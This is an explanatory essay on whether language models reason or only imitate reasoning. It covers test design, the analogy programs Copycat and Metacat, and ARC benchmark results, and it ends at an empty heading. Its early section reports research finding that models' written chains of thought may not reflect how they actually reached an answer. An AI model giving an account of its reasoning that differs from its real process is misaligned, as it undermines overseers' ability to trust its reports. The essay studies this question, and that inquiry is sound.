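# Do Language Models Reason or Imitate Reasoning? Tests of Pattern Perception, Analogy, Self-Checking and Self-Monitoring

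## What it means to reason or to imitate reasoning, and what a test must do

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from an enormous body of text, to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it produces a likely next piece of text, adds it to the input, and repeats. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of its output has the form of reasoning, with premises, steps and a conclusion. Since the early 2020s, researchers have argued over whether anything like reasoning produces this text, or whether the models have only learned what written reasoning looks like. They have built many tests to find out.

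Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* gives a workable description of reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion by linking steps that follow logically from one another. For testing purposes, imitation means using recall or shallow cues to produce text that resembles the product of reasoning, without a process that would carry over to new cases. A schoolchild who recites a proof of Pythagoras's theorem by heart is imitating in this sense, even if every line is right.

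In 2022 researchers found that language models do better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt includes some written-out reasoning, or just the request to "think step by step". The model then writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. This could help because a model can do only so much computation before it must produce the next piece of text, but whatever it writes becomes input for what follows, so the steps can serve as scratch paper. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites a mathematical result that models that write intermediate steps can solve a strictly larger class of problems than models that must answer at once.

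A reasoning model is a language model whose training makes it write such steps without prompting. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first. As Kempt and Lavie describe the training, developers often begin by having the model copy step-by-step solutions that people wrote. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a higher score. The score may come from a second model that has learned human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the work. This training could give rise to a dispute, because copying teaches the model what reasoning looks like, while rewarding correct final answers favours any method that produces them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes these models as ones that "show their working", though its title suggests that the working they show may differ from how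 they reached the answer.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether a language model really reasons combines three questions, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones. The first is whether the model's answers to new problems are right, including problems whose solutions it cannot have seen. The second is whether the process that produces those answers has the structure of reasoning, so that the conclusion depends on the premises through steps that would work as well on other premises. The third is whether any understanding or experience lies behind the answers and the process.

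A system's accuracy does not show how it reaches its answers. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP returns the matching entry from a table of past observations. EQUATION computes half of g times the time squared, the textbook law, which ignores air friction. In the example, LOOK-UP gets 83% right on an assessment and EQUATION gets 76%. Anyone who cares only about that score should prefer LOOK-UP. But EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, so it will give a sensible prediction for a time that nobody has measured, for which LOOK-UP has no entry.

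Chen and colleagues treat subjective experience as a further requirement, which an account of understanding may include or leave out. Researchers' tests of language models can provide evidence about answers and process, but not about experience. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block devised thought experiments in which faultless outward behaviour comes with no understanding. The word "understanding" is also hard to define. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) a talk by a philosopher who split understanding into 25 types.

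Most of the disagreement is about process. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes the output as a compelling illusion of inference. Kempt and Lavie argue instead that a system that imitates thinking out loud, tries out the paths it has written and revises them is thereby reasoning, although its lack of grounding in the world makes that reasoning brittle.

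Part of this disagreement is verbal. By imitation, Kempt and Lavie mean that the model copies the outward form of human deliberation. A system could do that and still use a process that carries over to new cases, in which case it would not be imitating in the sense that matters for a test. The process doesn't have to be a human one either. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a network that has learned a general method of addition unlike anything taught in school. That network can add, whereas one that looks up sums in a giant memorised table cannot, even if it scores well. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the habit of dismissing every non-human method as fake.

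### Why solved research problems did not end the dispute

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The result nearly settles whether such models can find correct answers to hard problems, but not whether they reason. Nobody Quanta Magazine interviewed for its July essay denies that reasoning models produce significant and correct results.

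The essay documents a continuing disagreement about how language models do it. Mitchell's summary is that chain-of-thought reasoning works, but the text need not be faithful to what goes on inside the model, and much of it can be removed without harm. There is evidence for both of the last two claims. In 2025 the laboratory of Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss in performance on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps in leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

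Kambhampati hypothesizes that the models perform "approximate retrieval", assembling an answer from many similar examples in the training data rather than looking up a stored one. In his view, the written steps help roughly as mumbling to oneself helps to jog a memory. He places this process between pattern matching and reasoning, nearer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI flatly disagrees and says the model reasons as a human would. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reported a well-known sceptical result, that accuracy collapsed completely once puzzles passed a certain complexity. Bubeck dismisses this result and blames a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

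The sceptical findings concern the written text, and a model could write rubbish while its internal computation worked properly. Many of the findings also come from smaller open models, and every researcher in the essay granted that such results may not carry over to the newest systems. But outsiders can't easily check whether they do, because the leading companies keep raw chains of thought private. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

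The proof does not settle the disagreement between Bubeck and Kambhampati either. It rules out recall, since there was no answer to recall, but it could still be a clever recombination of known methods, and it is unclear where recombination stops and reasoning starts. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell calls joining two unexpected areas of mathematics creative, but she also says she does not know how to talk about transfer to new domains when a system's training has covered "everything".

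Someone who only wants theorems can check the proofs and ignore how the model produced them. The process matters when nobody can check the result, because then the only reason to trust an answer is that the method behind it is sound.

The vocabulary adds to the problem. The essay revives a complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 coined "wishful mnemonics" for programmers' habit of naming code UNDERSTAND and then believing that it understands. He advised them to name it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone. The term "reasoning model" deserves the same caution because it describes how a model was trained and doesn't establish that the model reasons.

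### Scores and abilities

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished performance, the score a system gets on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is supposed to measure. Millière and Rathkopf define the terms without presupposing a mind. They take performance to be how closely behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence to be the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Hu (2026), in *AI Model Evaluation*, explains that competence can be measured only through some task. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics has it multiply three-digit numbers and infers from its answers whether it has the general ability.

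Performance on a test can overstate competence, as when a student cheats, or understate it, as when a student who knows the material freezes in the exam.

A language model can pass a test without the ability being tested, or fail it despite having that ability. In the 2026 interview, Mitchell describes a system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers well, and kept answering them when the researchers withheld the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions gave the answers away. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the reverse with a study of grammar. Researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better, or they can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. The direct comparison often makes the same model look more competent, since a model may favour correct grammar in its predictions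 and still handle an explicit question about grammar badly. A model can also fail a problem with a short chain of thought and solve it with a longer one, so the amount of computation matters too.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers watch for models that pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure, but tend to forget that a model can have the ability and fail because something else interferes. This seems true of much of the sceptical literature, though enthusiasts overlook the first possibility at least as often.

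### When a result is evidence

Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her 2025 lecture to AI researchers. Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A board examined him in 1904 and declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood where Hans could not see his face. Hans had been stopping his taps in response to tiny, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression.

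More sums under the old conditions would have been useless, however hard the sums. A horse that calculates and a horse that reads faces both tap correctly when an informed questioner stands in view. Pfungst found a situation where the two hypotheses predict different results, and a test of reasoning has to do the same. The standard measure of how well it succeeds is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result if reasoning) / P(result if imitation)

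Here P is a probability. A ratio of 1 means that the result is not evidence either way. The odds in favor of reasoning after seeing the result are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the ratio.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reasoning system would solve a famous river-crossing puzzle with probability 0.9 and an imitator with probability 0.8, since the puzzle and its solution are all over the internet. If a model solves it, the ratio of these probabilities is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so someone who started with a 50% chance that the model reasons should raise it only to 53%. Now suppose the puzzle is altered so that the well-known solution fails. The reasoning system succeeds slightly less often, with probability 0.8, while the imitator mostly reproduces the old solution and succeeds with probability 0.1. The ratio for success is now 8, which raises the chance from 50% to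 89%. The ratio for failure is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which lowers the chance from 50% to 18%.

The same arithmetic shows how a good test can become a poor one. Suppose the altered puzzle also requires long, careful counting, which the system does poorly for unrelated reasons, so that even a reasoning system solves it with probability only 0.3. A failure then has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, about 0.78, and shows very little, as with the anxious student. Or suppose the altered puzzle becomes popular and its solution enters the training data of later models, which researchers call contamination. The puzzle is then a familiar one and its ratio falls back towards 1.1, so a test that is excellent for one year's models can be useless for the next year's.

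Nobody knows the true probabilities, and "imitation" covers several different things. Altering a puzzle guards against recall of its text, but it may do nothing against approximate retrieval from similar puzzles or against a shortcut, meaning an unintended regularity in the test items that points to the right answer. Adding more items also helps less than one would hope. Ten altered puzzles do not multiply the odds by 8 ten times if one shortcut solves them all.

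Tests can also produce evidence other than scores. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence from behaviour, which is always open to rival explanations, from evidence about a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads some property off those numbers, can show that the information a reasoner would need is present. If researchers then change the activations and the answer changes to match, the model was probably using that information. There would be no particular reason to expect such a match if the model were imitating reasoning from surface cues.

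### Four abilities that looked hard to fake

Researchers have concentrated on abilities where, they hoped, imitation would have little to work with.

Pattern perception is the clearest case. François Chollet built his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (2019) from small puzzles. In each, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, quote his aim of measuring "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". Memorised answers should be of little use because the solver has to find a new rule.

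Analogies add another obstacle. If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? The natural answer, pqrt, shares no letter with the example. The two changes share only a relation, "replace the last letter with its successor", so a system that matches on surface resemblance should go wrong. Researchers have long used analogy as a test bed for this reason, and their work includes Copycat and Metacat, two programs whose analogy-making can be inspected.

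Checking one's own answers looked hard to fake because, to approve only the right ones, a system has to go back to the problem, or at least have some information about the answer that it did not use the first time. Writing "Let me verify this. Yes, that is correct" is not enough, since that is as easy to write under a wrong answer as under a right one. Mitchell recalls an early mathematical discovery program, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, that produced hundreds of combinations of ideas. Most were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones.

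Monitoring one's own processing seemed the hardest ability to imitate. The training text is full of people reporting doubt, confidence and second thoughts, so a model can learn to copy how people make such reports. But the text doesn't record the model's own state as it works on a given question, and accurate reports of that state would seem to require some access to it. Even so, a model can express doubt without that access. It can express doubt about the date of an obscure battle, for example, merely because people tend to be unsure about obscure battles.

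## Copycat and Metacat, two programs whose analogy-making can be inspected

Researchers who test a language model usually see its answer and have to infer the process. With two older programs, Copycat and Metacat, anyone can inspect the steps between the question and the answer. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, and his student Melanie Mitchell developed Copycat in the 1980s and early 1990s as a model of how people make analogies. James Marshall, another of Hofstadter's students, later extended it into Metacat. Both programs work on letter puzzles like the one about pqrs. Marshall's *Metacat Home Page* offers the source code, with instructions for running the program one step at a time and for replaying a run exactly.

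Marshall (2002), in *Metacat*, quotes Hofstadter's view that brains seem to be conscious because of two features of their organisation. The first is that they have concepts, which link what a person perceives to earlier experience. The second is that they monitor themselves, which allows a complex self-model to develop and gives them a great deal of control over their own behaviour. Copycat was an attempt to model concepts, and Metacat adds self-monitoring. Neither program is evidence about consciousness, but each makes one of these features concrete enough to examine.

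### How Copycat works

Copycat's world consists of the 26 letters and three relations: sameness, successor and predecessor. It does not represent the letters' sounds or shapes. The alphabet does not wrap around, so *a* has no predecessor and *z* has no successor. Mitchell's *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001) describes four components that interact in this world.

The Slipnet is a network of linked concepts such as "successor", "rightmost", "group" and "opposite". Each concept has an activation level, a number for how relevant it currently seems. Activation spreads to neighbouring concepts and fades unless something renews it. The links also determine which concepts can replace one another, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call slippage. For instance, if abc changes to abd, most people change kji to lji. They see that kji runs backwards, so they let "rightmost" slip to "leftmost".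 The Slipnet labels the link between those two concepts "opposite", and the slippage becomes easier when the concept "opposite" is active.

The Workspace holds the puzzle's letters and the structures the program builds on them. These include groups of letters, bridges between corresponding parts of two strings, and a rule describing how abc changes to abd.

Small pieces of code called codelets do the building. One might propose that b is the successor of a, another evaluates the proposal, and a third builds the link if it looks strong enough. No central program directs them. Codelets run in a random order weighted towards promising ideas, so most of them explore likely ideas and a few explore unlikely ones.

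Temperature measures disorganisation in the Workspace. It starts at 100 and falls as good structures accumulate. It also controls the randomness of the codelets' decisions, which are nearly random at high temperatures and nearly deterministic at low ones.

In 1,000 runs on the puzzle "abc becomes abd; what does mrrjjj become?", Copycat answered mrrkkk 705 times. It gave the more surprising answer mrrjjjj only 42 times. That answer leaves the letters alone and continues the sequence of group lengths, changing 1-2-3 to 1-2-4. Mitchell follows one such run in detail, showing steps that the answer alone would not reveal. A codelet happened to record the length of rr, but this led to nothing further and the concept of length lost activation. Later the program treated the single m as a group of length one, which activated "length" again, and codelets then linked 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. The average final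 temperature was lower for mrrjjjj (21) than for mrrkkk (43), which means that the rarer answer rested on better-organised structures.

### A dead end at the letter z

If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to? Most people say xya, treating the alphabet as a circle. Hofstadter and Mitchell ruled out that answer because they wanted to study how a solver deals with an impasse.

In a typical run, codelets find that b follows a and c follows b. This activates "successor" in the Slipnet, so codelets look for more successors and find them in xyz. Other codelets build bridges from a to x, b to y and c to z, since the letters in each pair have the same position. Another builds the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". The temperature falls, and the program tries to apply the rule to xyz, but z has no successor.

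After this snag, as Marshall calls it, Copycat breaks up some of its structures and tries again. Usually it rebuilds the same ones, because it is as likely as before to build bridges between letters in the same position and keeps no record that they just led to a snag. Marshall's 1999 dissertation, also titled *Metacat*, gives an average of nine snags per run, and sometimes twenty or thirty. His 2002 paper puts the extreme at thirty or forty. Eventually the program finds a way out by chance, often by building the more literal rule "replace the rightmost letter by d", which gives xyd.

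A simple model gives numbers like these. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of escaping, however many attempts have already failed. Then

average number of snags = (1 − p) / p

and an average of nine implies that p is 0.1. The chance of at least twenty snags is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, and the chance of at least thirty is about 4%. Copycat need not follow this model exactly, but its long repetitions are roughly what one would expect if failures left no trace.

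The answer wyz is better than xyd. The string abc starts the alphabet and xyz ends it, so the two can be seen as mirror images, with a corresponding to z and c to x. "Rightmost" then slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor", so the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives wyz. Copycat sometimes finds this answer, also by luck.

### What Metacat adds

Metacat keeps Copycat's parts and adds others, including the Temporal Trace, a record of its own processing. The Trace records only important events, such as a new rule, a snag or an answer. In one run on the xyz puzzle, 1,558 codelets ran and the Trace recorded twelve events. Codelets can search the Trace for patterns as they search the letters.

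Metacat stores each event with the themes that were most active at the time. A theme is a pair of concepts that sums up part of an interpretation. For example, the bridges from a to x and from c to z produce the theme "String-Position: identity", which means that letters in the same position correspond. A theme's activation ranges from −100 to +100. A positive value encourages structures that fit the theme, and a negative value discourages them.

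After several snags on xyz, the Trace contains several failures that share this theme. A type of codelet called the Jootser (short for "jumping out of the system") may then detect the similarity, which becomes more likely with more snags. The Jootser holds the shared theme at a strongly negative value for a while, which Marshall calls clamping. This makes bridges between letters in the same position hard to build, so the program tries other bridges, which can lead it to wyz.

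Clamping can also fail. Marshall describes a run on "eqe becomes qeq; what does abbbc become?" Metacat built a rule that swaps the letters, which makes no sense for a string with three different letters. It hit the snag at about step 1,100 and kept trying until step 4,280, when a Jootser detected the repetition and clamped a theme. Two more clamps brought no progress. At step 5,933 a Jootser detected the series of useless clamps, and the program stopped. Metacat had also built a more literal rule that would have given the answer qeeeq, but it favored the swapping rule for being more abstract. The clamps suppressed themes about how the strings correspond but didn't change this bias, so the program detected that it was stuck but not why.

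As Metacat stopped, it printed "this is getting boring, I can't think of anything else to try". Marshall wrote that wording into the program, and the boredom is a joke. Metacat's running commentary has an "Eliza mode", named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding. Switching this mode off makes the comments more neutral but doesn't change the processing. The evidence that Metacat detected its repetition is in the Trace and the clamps that followed, not in the printed sentence.

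### A criterion for self-monitoring

The contrast between the two programs suggests that a system monitors itself, at least in a minimal sense, if it detects a pattern in its own failures and changes its strategy because of that pattern. Researchers could apply this criterion to other systems.

Copycat doesn't meet this criterion. Its temperature is a kind of feedback, and Marshall counts it as a rudimentary form of self-watching, but a single number cannot record what went wrong or whether it has gone wrong before. Copycat eventually changes its strategy, but not because it has detected repetition. A program that gave up after every fifth failure would come closer to meeting the criterion, but it would still have no information about what the failures had in common. Metacat meets the criterion when a Jootser finds the common theme and suppresses it.

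The answer alone can't show whether a system meets the criterion. Copycat sometimes reaches wyz without monitoring anything, and in the run with twelve recorded events, Metacat got from its second snag to xyd by building another rule, much as Copycat might have done. It is better evidence if the chance of a change rises as similar failures accumulate, whereas in the simple model of Copycat it stays at 0.1. A more direct test is to erase the snags from the Trace or disable the Jootsers, which should bring the repetition back. Copycat is roughly Metacat without these parts, although the comparison isn't clean, because Marshall also changed how the program builds rules. His 2002 paper illustrates the mechanism with individual runs and gives no figure for how often clamping helps.

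Names like "Jootser" and "self-watching" are open to McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics. If Marshall had called the codelet G0034, we would describe it as a procedure that compares stored lists of themes and lowers a number. It would still meet the criterion, which depends only on what the system detects and does. The criterion is much weaker than Hofstadter's, since a system can meet it without anything like a complex model of itself.

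### Perception or mapping?

Copycat is also part of a dispute about what analogy is. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that making an analogy means mapping one structured description onto another. For example, water flows between two connected vessels because the pressure in one is higher, and heat flows between two bodies because one is hotter. Water and heat have little in common, but the relations match, with temperature corresponding to pressure.

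Gentner's structure-mapping theory constrains such a mapping. Each item may correspond to at most one item on the other side. If two statements correspond, the things they are about must correspond too. Among the mappings that meet these constraints, those that match whole systems of connected relations rank above those that match scattered resemblances. Anything known about the familiar case but missing from the new one then becomes a conjecture about the new one. A program called the Structure-Mapping Engine carries out this procedure.

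Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that the hard part is done before this program starts, because someone has to choose which facts about water and heat go into the descriptions, and choosing well requires already seeing part of the analogy. They argued that perceiving a situation and mapping it cannot be separated "even in principle", and offered Copycat as a model in which the two happen together. Copycat can treat jjj as three letters or as one group, depending partly on what it is comparing jjj with.

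Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998) that Copycat also relies on hand-coding. They pointed out that it doesn't see anything, since it starts from a symbolic description of three strings. Its designers chose by hand which concepts may slip into which, and how easily. It cannot learn, recall an earlier analogy or connect separate fields of knowledge. They contrasted it with Brian Falkenhainer's program PHINEAS, which uses the Structure-Mapping Engine as one component. PHINEAS was given the temperature changes of a hot brick in cold water, but no theory of heat. It retrieved a case of liquid flowing until pressures were equal, proposed a similar process for heat, and tested whether that would explain the observations.

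Forbus and colleagues have the better argument on separability. They discuss an experiment in which people compared an ambiguous drawing with one of two others, which had either three or four prongs. People reported seeing the same number of prongs in the ambiguous drawing as in the other one. So comparison does affect perception, but a system could produce this effect by alternating between a describing stage and a comparing stage. Physiologists learn a lot by studying the heart and lungs separately, even though these also depend on each other.

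The complaint that Copycat is confined to one domain is less clear-cut. Marshall replies that its letters are only abstract objects related to one another, and that the answer mrrjjjj transfers the idea of succession from letters to lengths, which is a small analogy between domains. This is a fair point about the puzzle, but Hofstadter and Mitchell had already put both "length" and "successor" into the Slipnet, whereas PHINEAS had to construct a process it did not already have.

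Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, had already called the dispute mistaken. In their view, Gentner's theory explains how someone understands an analogy once the two situations have been described, while Hofstadter's group wanted to explain where the descriptions come from. This seems right, and the distinction matters for tests. A solver given a list of relations only has to map them, while one given raw material has to find them first. If the second solver fails, its score doesn't show whether the problem was in finding the relations or mapping them.

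### A small world built by hand

Copycat and Metacat show that certain mechanisms are enough to produce flexible analogies and a little self-monitoring in a world of 26 letters, but not that the same mechanisms would work elsewhere. Mitchell wrote in 2001 that this "remains to be demonstrated" for realistic situations, which need far more concepts, though she expected the mechanisms to succeed there. Burns (1995), in his review *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, raised the possible criticism that the designer has to write the codelets in advance. Mitchell was later asked whether a program could learn the concept network instead. According to the workshop report *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), she thought that automatic program-writing methods might help but were still limited and needed a lot of search.

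A language model is one possible substitute for the hand-built network. *ARCANA* (2026) describes ConceptSIR, a method that replaces the Slipnet with a language model's prior knowledge and codelets with executable code. The resemblance is loose, since the slippage happens inside the language model, where nobody can watch it as they can in Copycat.

Other systems don't have to work the way these two programs do. Requiring a language model to have a Slipnet or a Temporal Trace would be the mechanistic chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf warn against. A model with neither could still meet the criterion for self-monitoring if it changed its approach because something in its computation had registered what its failed attempts had in common. It would not meet the criterion if it wrote "let me try a different approach" after every failure and then made the same mistake again.

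## Pattern perception tests that ask for the rule as well as the answer

Copycat's puzzles use one alphabet and three relations. The grid puzzles in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) are more varied. Each of the 1,000 puzzles, called tasks, has its own rule for turning an input grid into an output grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. In one example from *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026), any connected group of fewer than three tiles of the same colour turns green and everything else stays the same.

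Chollet wanted solvers to need no language and no facts about the world. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) explains that the only knowledge he assumed was basic knowledge that people may have from birth or acquire very early. This includes knowledge of objects, small numbers, comparisons such as "larger", and simple geometry such as lines, symmetry and containment. He also assumed a preference for simple rules. Many different rules fit any three examples, so without such a preference a task would have no single right answer.

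### Scores from 2020 to late 2026

The winning program in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That entry used a network that kept training on each task's examples while solving the task. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88% on a similar set of tasks.

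The foundation renamed the original test ARC-AGI-1 and released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but the rules have more steps, and a task takes people about 300 seconds rather than 30. At the end of 2025 the best commercial model scored 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). A year later, top scores on both tests are close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, tested in November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives scores of 97% and 98% for two people who tried the original private tasks. A broader sample of people averaged 64% on a public set.

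ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the pairs of grids with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. Leading models scored below 1% at launch. By November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

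Part of that rise comes from a change in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Another version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores in September 2026 as 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8% in the standard harness. The rise within the standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, is still very large. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the higher figure is arguably the fairer comparison with them.

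The games provide better evidence of rule-finding than the older puzzles. Each had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, which leaves little to recall. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and in its notes it recorded the mechanics of a game as short symbolic rules. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program for one game that compared its predictions with what happened. The games still have fixed, predictable mechanics and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not take the result to show general intelligence.

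### What a right grid leaves open

High scores on the two older tests are harder to interpret. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program and train on the correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have seen many puzzles of this kind in training, whether or not anyone intended it. Evaluators give models the grids as tables of numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, and the foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. But Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning.

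Beger and colleagues measured how much the familiar numbers help by replacing them with symbols such as "?" and "&" in otherwise identical puzzles. In two runs, GPT-5.2's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. Unfamiliar symbols may be harder to process, so earlier training on ARC may not account for the whole drop. GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its original score, so familiarity with the numbers explains only a minority of its successes.

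A correct grid also doesn't show which rule the solver used. Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC in 2023 to test whether a solver has grasped a concept or merely solved one puzzle. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and wrote ten tasks for each. Every task has three test inputs, for a total of 480, and Beger and colleagues count each input as a separate task.

Beger and colleagues gave these tasks to three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4). Each model had one attempt per task and had to return an output grid and the rule in words. The models received the grids as numbers in some runs and as pictures in others, with or without access to Python. The human results came from the 2023 study, in which people saw pictures and drew their answers.

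People got 73% right on their first attempt. At medium reasoning effort and without Python, o3 scored 77.1% with text but only 5.6% with images. Gemini scored 66.0% and 4.2%, and Claude 60.2% and 5.2%. Some of Claude's text errors were only in format, and accepting other grid formats would raise its text score to 72.5%. With Python, o3's image score rose to 29.2%, but the other two stayed below 7%.

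The team then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule correct-intended if it fitted the examples and used the concept the designers had in mind, correct-unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. For right answers, with text input and Python for the models, the percentages were:

| | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
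|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Humans (images) | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of the right answers from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, against about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is somewhat uncertain because many people described their rule too vaguely to classify. Leaving those descriptions out raises the figure to about 9%. Classifying the rules also takes judgement. When four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

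### Sorting shapes by their colour codes

In one ConceptARC task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, breaking ties by lowest colour number, and remove the first two. Its rule fits all the examples in the task.

Some invented grids show how that can happen. Suppose an example contains four shapes of equal size. From top to bottom they are blue (1), green (3), yellow (4) and red (2). The intended rule, removing the top and bottom shapes, removes blue and red. Gemini's rule, removing the two lowest numbers, removes the same shapes, so the example fits both rules. Now suppose the shapes in the test grid are, from top to bottom, cyan (8), blue (1), red (2) and orange (7). The intended rule removes cyan and orange, while Gemini's removes blue and red.

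The numbers assigned to the colors are arbitrary. If blue had the number 9 instead of 1, the picture would be the same but Gemini's rule would remove different shapes. The rule gave the wrong answer on the real test grid, but the team still classified it as correct-unintended because it fitted the examples.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. Another task asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest of them, which happened to be the middle one. In a task about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by how thinly its colour filled the area around it. This rule would also have worked on the task's other test inputs, so a few more tests of the same kind would not have exposed it.

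### Too high in text, too low in images

Accuracy can mislead in both directions, and the rules allow a rough estimate of how much. The share of all 480 tasks for which a model stated the intended rule includes tasks where its grid was wrong. For o3 with text input this is

0.756 × 72.7% + 0.244 × 9.4% ≈ 57%

where 0.756 and 0.244 are the shares of right and wrong grids, and 9.4% is the share of wrong grids that came with the intended rule. The same calculation for the other models, all with Python, gives:

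| | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With text input, o3's accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than the rate at which it found the intended rule, and Gemini's was 14 points higher. Claude's accuracy didn't overstate how often it found the intended rule overall, because it often stated the rule and then got the grid wrong. Although o3 got far more grids right than Claude, the two found the intended rule equally often.

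When given images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Many of their errors came from misreading the picture or misplacing objects. They misjudged the size of the grid, shifted objects slightly or confused colours. Such errors affected 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's. The size of the answer also seems to matter. On counting tasks, where the output is often a single short row, o3 scored 53% with images and people scored 61%. On tasks that require removing stray cells and copying the rest of the grid, o3 scored 23% and people scored 89%.

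Accuracy on image tasks can understate a model's ability to form abstract rules, because some wrong answers come from misreading the picture. Those errors are still real failures of perception. The near-perfect ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores of late 2026 don't show whether newer models have closed the gap between images and text, because the official evaluations give the grids as numbers.

### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

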